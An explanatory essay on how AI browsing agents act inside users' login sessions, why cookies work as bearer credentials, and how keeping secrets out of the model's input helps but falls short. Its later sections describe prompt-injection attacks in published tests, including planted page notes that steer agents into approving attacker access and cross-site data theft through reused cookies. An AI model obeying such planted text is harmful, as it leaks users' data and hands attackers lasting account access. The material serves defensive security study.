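# AI browsing agents, login sessions and access checks: what agents should see, and which checks they may pass

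## How a website knows who is logged in, and how an AI agent uses a browser

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser on a person's behalf. The person describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or returning a parcel, and the agent works through the pages until the task is done. Browser automation is much older than these agents. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with earlier tools such as Selenium and Puppeteer, which follow a fixed script. An agent uses a large language model to choose each step after reading the current page, so it can work on a site that its developers never prepared it for.

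Much of what people want done on the web requires a login, which raises two questions. One is whether an agent should ever receive the cookies, stored data and tokens that keep a person logged in. The other is whether an agent may get past an access check, meaning a login, bot test or age check that a site puts before its content or functions. Both questions depend on fairly old technology, which a small purchase can illustrate.

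### From the login to the cookie

Suppose that a person has an account at an online shop and asks an agent to reorder the coffee filters she bought in March.

HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, is mostly stateless, meaning that it does not link one request to the next. With HTTP alone, the shop would have to ask for her password at every click. To link requests, a server sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of text made up of a name and a value, which the browser returns with later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) sets out the current rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, announced their approval as a proposed standard in its *Protocol Action*.

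When the person logs in, her browser sends her username and password. The server checks them, perhaps asks for a code from her phone as well, and then creates a record that ties a long random identifier to her account. This starts a session, the period in which the site treats her browser as logged in. The identifier travels back to the browser in a cookie. Bingler, West and Wilander's 2023 draft of *Cookies* has a worked example, in which the server's response includes this line:

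`Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly`

From then on the browser adds `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` to each request that falls within the cookie's scope.

Now the agent takes over. It opens the order history, finds the filters, presses "buy again" and confirms. Every one of those clicks makes the browser send a request, and the browser attaches the same cookie that it would attach if the person had clicked. The server looks up the identifier, finds her account and accepts the order. Nothing in the cookie shows who or what is driving the browser. (The site may still guess from other signals, such as the timing of the clicks or the network address, and some sites do block automated browsers.)

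The agent did all this without reading the cookie. It used the session, and the browser handled the secret.

The session also gives the agent access to far more than one order. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who gives an agent only the item name, the purchase date and the reason for a return. The agent can still reach her full order history and payment details because it works inside her logged-in account. They distinguish an agent's "authorized scope", which the person and the task define, from its "reachable scope", which is whatever the environment exposes. An ordinary session cookie does not limit the agent to its authorized scope, because it identifies the whole account, including the address book.

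### What the cookie settings protect against

A server can attach settings to a cookie that control when the browser sends it and whether scripts can read it. With `Secure`, the browser sends the cookie only over an encrypted connection. With `HttpOnly`, scripts running in the page cannot read the cookie, though the browser still sends it. `SameSite` limits when the browser sends the cookie with requests triggered by a different website. `Strict` blocks the cookie on those requests, `Lax` allows it when the person follows an ordinary link, and `None` removes the limit.

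None of the three cookie settings blocks the agent at the shop. The connection is encrypted, no page script needs the cookie's value, and the clicks start from the shop's own pages, so the requests count as same-site. These settings guard against eavesdroppers, malicious scripts and other websites. Their designers assumed that whoever operates the browser is the account holder or has her permission.

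`HttpOnly` stops scripts in a page from reading a cookie, but the browser's debugging interface can still list it. Some agents use this same interface to click and type.

Many web applications also keep people logged in with tokens in local storage, a set of names and values that the browser keeps for each website and that the site's own scripts can read and write. The browser does not send these values automatically, so a script has to read the token and add it to a request. An access token is a string that a server accepts as permission to use an account or some part of it, usually for a short time. A refresh token lasts longer, and the application exchanges it for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so it is more valuable to a thief. Local storage has no equivalent of `HttpOnly`, so any script that gets into the page can read a token stored there.

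### Why a stolen session can defeat multi-factor authentication

Most of this session material works as a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever presents it. One example is the bearer token used in OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to her account at another without sharing her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. A plain session cookie works the same way.

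Multi-factor authentication requires something beyond the password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key. It normally runs at login, before the site issues the cookie that shows the login succeeded. Someone who copies the cookie's value into another browser never visits the login page, so they are never asked for a code. Changing the password may not lock them out unless the site also ends existing sessions.

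A stolen session cookie does not always work. The session may have expired, or the person may have logged out, in which case a well-built server deletes its record of the session and the copied cookie stops working. Some sites ask for the password again before a payment. Others tie the session to a cryptographic key on the device, so the cookie is no longer a pure bearer credential. Still, the risk is ordinary enough that consumer help pages mention it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, written for people leaving the company's discontinued Atlas browser, asks workplace administrators to remind users to handle cookie and session files as sensitive data.

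### The same-origin policy

A browser often holds several login sessions at once while also displaying pages from unfamiliar sites. The same-origin policy stops code from one origin from reading or acting on content from another. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port, roughly the front part of a web address.

If a person is logged in at her bank in one tab and opens a hostile page in another, a script on that page can make the browser send certain requests to the bank, for instance by submitting a form. The browser might attach the bank's cookie to those requests, which is largely why `SameSite` exists. But the script cannot read the bank's reply, so it cannot obtain her balance, and it cannot press "transfer" in the other tab.

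A browsing agent can read a page on one site and then enter information on another. It reads the bank's page because the person asked for a summary of her spending, and the text goes into the model's input. A minute later it fills in a form on another site. If it includes the balance in that form, information has crossed from one origin to the other without any script breaking a rule. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, identify the agent itself as an automated channel for such flows. On the benchmark they built to measure these flows, existing agentic browsers frequently violated the policy, both under attack and in benign settings. The benign cases suggest that detecting attackers would solve only part of the problem. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* attributes the conflict to the agent's design, which removes the isolation between sites so that the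 agent can be useful by reading any open tab and acting in logged-in services.

### How an agent reads a page

Every browsing agent runs a loop. Software describes the current page to the model, the model returns an action, the software carries it out, and the cycle repeats or ends (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*). The description of the page can take several forms.

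A screenshot shows the page roughly as a person sees it, including layout, pictures and pop-up windows. The model then has to work out where to click, which is difficult when the target is small. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) reports that agents struggled with calendar cells 24 pixels wide. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browsing agent, so he has both direct experience and a commercial interest. The evidence dates from late 2025, and newer models may well handle small targets better.

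The page source, or the DOM (the browser's live, structured version of it), gives exact elements instead of pixels, but it is very long. Vardanyan shows one form field, a text box for a weight in kilograms, that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. The accessibility tree, which browsers already build for screen readers, is shorter. It drops the decoration and keeps each element's role, label and state, so the same field takes only two entries, a heading and a text box. At the coffee-filter shop, the tree might have a single line for the "buy again" button. However, the tree's quality depends on the site's markup. Buttons without labels are hard to interpret, and the tree may not show that a dialog covers the button underneath. Vardanyan therefore combines the tree with screenshots, and such hybrids are common.

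The choice of what an agent reads affects which secrets it sees, as well as how reliably it works. A screenshot or accessibility tree of an order page does not normally contain the session cookie, but the page source may contain tokens that the site's developers wrote into it. A log of network requests can contain the cookie unless software removes it first. Agents for developers do read such logs. For example, Anthropic's guide to its browser extension, *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, lists console output, network requests and DOM state among the things its Claude models can read. All of this becomes agent-visible data, which means everything that enters the model's input, including screenshots, page text and tool results.

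The page's text, whatever its format, reaches the model in the same input as the person's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an AI system wrongly follows text in a page or file as an instruction. For example, an attacker might post a product review at the shop that reads like a notice from the site and asks for the customer's address in a form elsewhere "to complete the reorder". Shapira and colleagues divide such an attack into four stages. The attacker plants the text, the agent collects it with the rest of the page, the model treats it as a legitimate command and changes its plan, and the agent carries out the new plan with all the access it has. The attacker needs only a place to post, not a flaw in the browser's code or a stolen password. Shapira and colleagues had success with task-aligned injections, which pose as help with the person's task. One of their examples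 is a false system note recommending another website "for a more complete analysis".

### Where the agent runs, and whose sessions it starts with

How much damage such text can do depends a good deal on which accounts the agent's browser is logged in to. Four arrangements were in use in late 2026.

An agent that runs as an extension in the person's own browser has her login sessions from the start, so if she is logged in at the shop, the agent is too. Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's extension both work this way. In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI recommends its extension for tasks that need a signed-in browser, with Gmail, Salesforce and LinkedIn as examples. On installation, Chrome may ask the person to let the extension read and change all her data on all websites. OpenAI adds a narrower control: by default, the agent asks before it uses each new site. After an upgrade in October 2026, the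 extension can read across open tabs and take control of them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the extension has about 7 million users and also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera.

A browser with a built-in agent gives much the same result without an add-on. Perplexity's Comet is meant to replace a person's usual browser, and its agent acts through the accounts she has logged in to there. Google has built an agent called auto browse into Chrome. Jacobs's *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* describes how it works in dedicated tabs with simulated mouse and keyboard input. Tabs in one Chrome profile ordinarily share its cookies. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reports that Google can also let the agent use saved passwords. Access was still limited in October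 2026, when Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features* listed it as available to paying subscribers in India and the United States, in English. OpenAI also built such a browser, Atlas, and shut it down in August 2026.

With a separate local profile, the agent's browser runs on the person's computer but keeps its own cookies and history, so it starts without her sessions. The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser of this kind, whereas Comet is a browser with an agent built in. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app's browser does not use her Chrome profile, so the agent would be logged out of the shop until she logged in there too. Browser Use, an open-source agent, opens the person's installed copy of Chrome if it can find one, but with a fresh profile. Ukani and colleagues confirmed from its source code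 that her history and passwords do not load. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents in clean local browsers can still reach files on the machine.

A browser on the provider's servers shares the least with her own. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the cloud browser takes no cookies, saved passwords, open tabs or existing logins from her device. To reorder the filters, she would log in through a form that passes her password to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The session then stays on the remote machine for later tasks until it expires or she clears it. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer logged in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use the same logged-in browser from a Mac.

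A separate profile or a cloud browser starts with no login sessions, but once the person logs in to the shop there, the agent has a session like any other. The agent still has no session with her bank or email unless she logs in to those there too.

Even when a person's browser and session cookie stay on her laptop, page content, such as a screenshot of her order history, can be sent elsewhere. Auto browse runs in tabs on the person's own computer, but Jacobs reports that Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, where the Gemini models process them. OpenAI stores activity from its Chrome extension, including page text and screenshots, when that activity becomes part of the model's context.

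## Seeing a credential and acting inside a session

When the agent at the coffee-filter shop pressed "buy again", the browser sent the session cookie and the model never read it. People who say an agent "has access" to an account may mean this arrangement or one of two others.

The secret may be in the model's input, either because the person typed her password into the prompt or because a tool returned the cookie's value with the rest of its output. In *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, Copes ranks pasting the password into the prompt as the worst of four patterns he finds in use, and would accept it only for something like a throwaway test account.

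The agent may instead act in a logged-in session without seeing the credential. Claude in Chrome and Comet ordinarily work this way, as does an agent that waits while a password manager fills in the login form.

The agent may instead have delegated authorization, a permission issued to the agent itself and limited in scope and time. If the shop could give the agent a token for reordering past purchases, up to $30, until Friday, the agent would not need the person's session. Few consumer sites offer such tokens. Copes points out that banks and airlines offer no such permission for personal accounts, so the agent can get in only through the login form.

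These conditions can overlap. An agent with the $30 token in its prompt has a limited permission and also sees a secret, though a much less valuable one than a session cookie. It therefore helps to ask separately which secrets can reach the model's input and what the agent can do, because a reassuring answer to one question doesn't imply a reassuring answer to the other.

### The confused deputy

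Computer scientists described the problem of borrowed authority long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. To let the compiler record usage statistics, the company gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

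The customer had not stolen a password, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the directory permission, with no way to specify which one to use.

Hardy also explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write in the system directory, but some customers might have legitimate files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not have made it write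 to the billing file because he had no capability for that file.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through. A program with ambient authority cannot identify which authority it is using, so it cannot reserve each one for its proper purpose.

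Cookies work like those doors. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), an earlier cookie standard, warns that browsers attach cookies to a request even when the party who triggered it does not know what the cookies contain. The web address identifies what to act on and the cookie authorizes the action, so an attacker can supply the address while the victim's browser supplies the cookie. `SameSite` exists to limit such forged requests from hostile tabs.

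A browsing agent reopens the gap because text on a page can influence which button the agent presses, and the person's session authorizes the press. `SameSite` does not apply to the agent's choice of button.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases in which the agent has permission to use a resource but the user who gave the command does not. Its example is an employee who asks a company assistant for everyone's salaries. By this definition, an agent that misbehaves in its owner's session is not a confused deputy, because the owner is allowed to do everything the agent does. Hardy's description fits this case better if whoever wrote the malicious page counts as the one making the request, since that person has no rights in the owner's account and gains the use of the owner's rights. The remedy in the salary case is to make the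 agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own. This gives no protection in a personal session, where a browsing agent already acts with the user's permissions.

### The case for isolation

Isolation is a design in which software outside the model keeps session material out of agent-visible data. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Whatever a model reads, it can repeat, or an attacker can trick it into sending.
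2. Logs and providers keep copies of what the model reads.
3. A bearer credential works elsewhere and later.
4. The browser attaches the cookie anyway, so the agent rarely needs its value.

If all four hold, showing the model a session cookie creates a risk and gains almost nothing.

Few dispute that a model can repeat what it reads. It is less clear how easily an attacker can exploit this, because developers train models to resist prompt injection and the training helps. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that these defenses impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's argument that the risk can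 never be fully removed, and that a system unable to tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Even a small chance of leaking a secret matters when that secret gives access to a whole account.

Credentials also leak with no attacker present. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found credential leaks in 520 of them (3.1%). In 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerabilities, a developer had left in a debugging line that printed a key, and agent software feeds printed output into the model's context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that, in the agents it examined, tools called one after another share a single context with no deliberate isolation between them. A key printed at step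 two can therefore still be in the model's input at step nine, when the agent opens a hostile page. Most of this evidence concerns software keys rather than browser cookies, but a cookie printed by a debugging tool would enter the context the same way.

The claim about copies depends more on the product. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how one pasted secret spreads into conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all of which are meant to retain information. Someone who runs a model on her own computer and keeps no logs avoids most of this. Copes notes that Bitwarden, a password manager, recommends a local model for the tool that lets an assistant read a person's stored passwords. For everyone else, deleting the secret is unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that credentials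 removed from 107 code repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. Public code spreads further than a private chat log, so those figures are a poor guide to how many copies a chat leaves. Still, once a cookie has entered a log, the dependable response is to end the session on the server, which makes every copy of the cookie useless.

Barth confirms that a copied cookie can work in another browser or be replayed later, even if its contents are signed or encrypted. How long it keeps working depends on the site. Barth gives two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session, and some sites allow longer.

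If a cookie stays valid for 30 days and a person supervises a task for 10 minutes, a thief who copied the cookie at the start could use it for 43,200 minutes, or 4,320 times as long as the person watched. This ratio doesn't measure damage, since ten minutes can be enough to empty an account. It falls sharply if the person logs out when the task ends or if the site ties the session to their device.

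The argument depends most on the premise that agents do not need to read cookie values. If they did, the other three premises would be reasons for caution, but people would often accept the risk. In ordinary browsing they do not, because the browser attaches the cookie. The same separation can work outside a browser. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault, a separate service that holds credentials and adds them to outgoing requests. Sandboxed code sent a request to GitHub and received a logged-in reply, although neither the code nor the request it prepared contained the credential. Three services that echo back whatever they receive showed no trace of the credential. All 16 checks gave the intended security result. Kenney and colleagues work for the company that makes the vault, call their sample small, and did not test browser tools. Their result shows that the design can work, but not how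 often it fails.

### Harm without a visible cookie

A misled agent can do serious damage without ever seeing a cookie. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, placed a two-sentence note on a web page to steer an agent into approving a third party's access to the user's account, or into registering a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data. Without a defense, the unauthorized action went through in all 73 attack runs. Keeping the cookie out of the model's input would not have helped, because the attack used the session and didn't require the cookie's value.

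Small chances also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent reads 50 hostile pages, each with a 1% chance of misleading it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one page succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At 0.1% per page, it is about 5%. Real attempts are not independent. Fifty copies of a note that the model ignores will probably all fail, but an attacker who can revise the note after each failure may do better than the formula suggests. Most pages are not hostile, so an ordinary person's agent would have to browse a lot to encounter 50 hostile ones.

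Advocates of isolation concede much of this. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated on a five-point scale. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connection with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the company's own judgments, not measurements, but the ordering makes sense because a vault hides a token without reducing what the token permits.

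Isolation does prevent an attacker from taking the token. *Credentials should never reach the model*, by DataRobot, which sells agent software, says that isolation turns credential theft into, at worst, an attempted misuse that limits on the agent may still catch. Those limits can't stop an attacker who has copied a cookie, because the cookie works from the attacker's own computer at any time, without the agent.

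Hossen's experiment shows a limit to this reassurance, though. When an agent approves a third party's access, the attacker receives his own permission, which can outlast both the task and the session, so he no longer needs the cookie. Creating a software key, adding a forwarding rule to a mailbox or changing the recovery address could have the same effect. An agent that can do these things unsupervised can give away lasting access, however well the browser hides its secrets. Actions that create new access therefore deserve at least as much protection as the cookie.

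So isolation helps but is not enough. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) concludes that oversight of an agent's actions has to run in code outside the model, where page content cannot manipulate it. Hossen's results give this some support, since 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded when the model was instructed that only the user's task could authorize a grant.

### Tasks that seem to need the value

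Developers raise a different objection, that some work requires the secret, and their usual example is debugging a login. A developer's agent finds that her site logs users out after every click, and its next step is to look at the cookie.

Most such faults lie in the cookie's settings, not its value. The site may have set the cookie for the wrong domain or given it too short a life, or `SameSite` may be blocking it. A tool can report the cookie's name, scope, expiry time and settings, and whether its value changed after login, while showing a placeholder for the value. Kenney and colleagues hit a similar fault during their own test, when a connection to FRED, an economic data service, failed with a message that the key was not set. The vault was sending the key in a request header, but FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address, and they could explain this without printing the key.

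Some faults involve the credential's value, such as a token that the software cuts short or encodes wrongly. The agent can investigate most of these using a test account. Because the test session protects nothing sensitive, the agent can read everything in it, and the developer can end the session afterwards.

Passing a session to a script is harder because the script needs the real value. Amazon Web Services' *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a common compromise. The agent writes a reference that names the secret, and a wrapper program swaps in the real value in a separate process, outside the model's context. AWS calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". One reason is that the agent can write a script that prints the secret, and the output then goes back to the model. Chen and colleagues often found this debugging leak. References therefore protect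 well against accidents but less well against an agent that an attacker has misled. It is safer for trusted software to make the authenticated request and return only the result. DataRobot recommends this even when a service requires a broad token, and warns against handing the token to the agent "just this once".

These cases justify exceptions for a named purpose, and they do not show that a shopping agent needs a tool for reading cookies.

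### Which route reveals which secret

Whether a secret stays out of the model's input depends on which tools the agent has. The table describes how browsers usually behave, but the details vary with the product and the site's design.

| Route | Secrets it can reveal | What it does not normally reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Codes, keys and links visible on the page; a password if the field shows its characters; the web address if the picture includes it | Cookies and local storage, unless a developer panel displays them |
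| Page source or DOM | Tokens that developers wrote into the page; full link addresses; hidden form fields | Cookies and local storage |
| Script injected into the page | Cookies without `HttpOnly`; tokens in local storage; the text behind the dots in a password field | Cookies with `HttpOnly`; other websites' data |
| Debugging interface | All cookies, including those with `HttpOnly`; local storage; headers in network requests | Little, unless software filters the results |
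| Files on disk | Cookies and stored data in the browser's profile, though some browsers encrypt them; keys in configuration files; saved logs | Secrets held only in memory or on the server |

A screenshot is the safest of the five for cookies but a poor choice for anything the page displays. In an example for Browser Use, Copes turns off screenshots while the agent handles a password, reasoning that a picture of a filled password field puts the password in the model's context. Browsers normally show dots in such fields, so the risk is mainly on sites that have an option to show the characters or use a plain text box.

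The debugging interface can run scripts, so in practice it is often also the tool used to inject them. A designer who wants an agent to click and type can build on it without giving the model access to the interface's cookie commands.

Blocking one way to reach an outcome achieves little if another remains available. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured this in coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as reading a credentials file. The planning mode of OpenCode, an open-source agent, restricts ordinary file editing but leaves the command line available, so it could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode. The planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line, which cut the total from 552 outcomes to 76. A browsing agent that may not list cookies but may open any file on the computer has much the same weakness as OpenCode's planning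 mode.

### Secrets that look like page content

The table works best for secrets that browsers were built to hide. Other secrets appear to the user as ordinary text, so an agent that reads pages for the user will read them too.

Suppose the shop emails a six-digit code at login and the agent has her inbox open. Reading the code puts a secret in the model's input, but the code typically works once and expires within minutes, so a copy in a log is soon harmless. The inbox is the larger exposure, because it receives codes and password resets for many other accounts. An authenticator app calls for more care. The app derives each code from a stored secret, and anyone who learns that secret can generate every future code. Copes describes how Browser Use keeps the stored secret outside the model and produces a fresh code when the agent needs one. (Whether the agent should be the one to enter the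 code is a question about access checks, and hiding the secret does not answer it.)

An emailed login link is a secret web address. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, from the web standards body W3C, uses the term capability URL for an address that grants access to anyone who has it. Such a link resembles Hardy's capability, since it names a resource and authorizes its use in one step. Miller and colleagues explain that most capability systems keep capabilities apart from ordinary data, so that a program cannot copy one into a text file. A login link, however, is ordinary data, so a model that reads it can repeat it. Often the model does not need to read it, because the agent can pick the button labeled "Sign in" and the browser will follow the address behind it. If the link is single-use, it then stops working, and a cookie keeps the agent logged in. W3C's *Capability URLs*, an earlier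 draft, lists single-use password reset addresses as a good use of the technique. A link that keeps working for a week is closer to a password, because anyone who obtains it in that time can use it again.

Some sites put the session identifier in the address of every page. Barth suggested a related defense against forged requests, storing secrets in addresses so that an attacker would have to supply them. The W3C guidance warns that people and software do not generally treat addresses as secret. A reviewer of its draft, in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, thought it a mistake to encourage the practice at all. Browsing agents strengthen the reviewer's case, because agent software commonly gives the model the current address at each step so that it can keep its place. On such a site, every step would then include the live session identifier. Software can replace the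 identifier with a placeholder and restore it when the browser sends the request, but it will sometimes misidentify which part of a long address is the secret.

The most awkward case is a software key that the account holder creates on a settings page, which many services then display for her to copy. `HttpOnly` doesn't protect the key, because the key is page content. Leaking it can be more dangerous than leaking a cookie, because it may remain valid until someone revokes it. If the person asks her agent to create a key and paste it into another service, the simplest design puts the key into the model's input, which may have contained no secrets when the task began. Software could carry the key between the two pages without showing it to the model if it recognizes the key before the next screenshot. Otherwise, the agent needs to stop and hand over to the person, who copies the key herself.

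## What tests of AI browsers have found

If the argument for isolation is right, hiding the cookie should stop an attacker from copying a session but not from misusing it through the agent. Researchers have now attacked enough real products to check this. Most of the reported attacks did not need the cookie's value, and in a few cases hostile code stole secrets without involving the model.

### The University of Washington study

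In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. These were Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome (which they call Claude for Chrome), Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting in which it operates pages itself. They assumed that an attacker would eventually trick the agent, and mainly asked what the browser would then let it read and do.

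One test page stated that Alice likes cats, and it contained a frame, an area that displays another page. The framed page stated that Alice likes horses. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each agent which animals Alice likes, and an answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the frame. They put koalas in another tab and donkeys in hidden text. Another page showed pigs to browsers with a certain cookie and cows to browsers without it. When an agent failed, they repeated the attempt at least three times in fresh chats. They counted a single success as a yes, so a "yes" in the table doesn't mean that the agent usually succeeded.

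| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads a masked password | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | No | After switching to Agent Mode |
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, after a January update |
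| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

Four agents read frames from other sites, which the same-origin policy prevents scripts from doing. The other products did not read frames even from the same site. One of these, Copilot, seemed not to detect frames at all, but it was the only agent that read tabs from different sites without asking.

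Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could read a password hidden behind dots, so they had access to more than a screenshot of the page. Claude in Chrome could also run its own scripts in a page, including inside frames from other sites, which no other product did. It is an extension with access to every site, and Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* lists scripting among the extension's required permissions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call script injection the most dangerous capability an agent might have.

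The researchers then built three attacks from these capabilities. In the data theft attack, a user asks Atlas to summarize a page that contains a frame from another site. The page includes instructions to add the frame's contents to the summary and enter it in a form, which automatically sends it to the attacker. Atlas in Agent Mode followed these instructions. The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame taking content from the surrounding page. This second version is the more realistic threat, because sites with private data often block other pages from framing them, whereas many pages carry advertisements in frames.

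Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the same preconditions, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find a prompt injection that worked on them. Their search was not extensive. Their basic test was to ask the agent to do whatever the page instructed, and these three declined. That is little evidence of how the agents would respond to a skilled attacker.

The second attack forges an action on another site. Claude in Chrome read an instruction in a frame from one site, then ran a script that changed a page from another. The user had to confirm the step before the script ran, so the test shows that the agent can do this but does not demonstrate a complete attack.

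The third attack plants false information in the agent's memory and needs no prompt injection. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice likes, drawn from pages on different sites. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site with a false phone number, Comet might later have given the user that number as her bank's.

Hiding the cookie would not have prevented any of these three attacks. Every product answered from the personalized version of the cookie page, so each agent saw what the logged-in user would see. That content is what the attacker wants in the first attack, and getting it doesn't require the cookie. Isolation could have helped protect the masked passwords, because software can withhold a password field's contents from the model. Script injection is harder to contain, because a script could often send the tokens and cookies it can access straight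 to an attacker, bypassing any filter on the model's input. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not test this.

The testers recorded what each agent did, but often could not tell whether a product lacked a capability or its model had declined to use it. In Firefox the limit is clearly in the design, since the browser sends the model only the outer page's text, and only when the user presses a button. The cause is less clear in Atlas without Agent Mode, which sometimes included framed content in early trials and later stopped. This suggests that the model was refusing. The difference matters because a better-worded attack may overcome a refusal, but it cannot give the agent a capability that the browser doesn't provide.

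The study also used permissive settings, running Claude in Chrome with confirmation prompts turned off and Atlas in its logged-in mode. The only complete data theft in the study was on Atlas, which OpenAI has since shut down. The theft still shows that the design can fail in this way, and three other products shared the relevant features at the time.

All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. The paper states that Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That is surprising given the Atlas demonstration, although the demonstration used a simplified injection. In a separate FAQ from April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner list Firefox among both the vendors that declined and those that had not replied, so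 its position is unclear.

The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The FAQ is milder and advises caution, especially with Claude in Chrome. It describes Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work through gifts.

### Attacks that reuse the person's cookies

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026 by a security firm, gives a more general account of how such attacks fit together. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat, including the agent's local state; the outside servers that run the model; the websites the person uses, each a zone of its own; and the rest of the internet. Data can cross between these zones in four harmful ways:

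- **Injection:** untrusted content enters the chat.
- **Context in:** private data from a website enters the chat.
- **Reverse context in:** data from the chat changes something on the person's side, such as which account she is logged in to.
- **Context out:** data from the chat leaves in a request to an outside server.

Prompt injection alone can make an agent repeat falsehoods. Trail of Bits got one to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. If the agent can also send data from its chat to outside sites, an injection can leak the conversation. If it can also bring data from other sites into the chat, an attacker can get private data from those sites.

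Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack that uses the user's own cookies. The user asks for a summary of a document or page that an attacker controls. Instructions in it send the agent to another site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookie to the agent's request, so the site returns their private page. The agent then puts a detail from that page, in this test the user's name, into a web address and opens the address, which sends the detail to whoever is monitoring it.

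Trail of Bits compares this to the forged requests that `SameSite` is meant to limit. It is worse in one respect, because the agent can read the site's reply and pass it on, which a hostile script cannot do.

In another attack, the researchers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of her messages, the agent collected contact names or snippets from other conversations. It could send these out through Instagram's own chat, so a barrier between sites would not have stopped this version of the attack. In a further attack, a page contained an emailed login link for the attacker's account. The agent opened the link and silently logged the user in to that account. She might then enter private information there, thinking the account was hers.

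None of this depends on the model reading a cookie. In the login attack, the attacker doesn't even want the user's cookie, because the aim is to give her a new one. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a stronger measure than hiding cookies. The agent's tools should run in a separate browser that has none of the person's cookies, history or stored data. This would have stopped the cross-site theft, but the agent could no longer use her accounts unless she logged in to them again in the separate browser. (As a longer-term measure, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents.)

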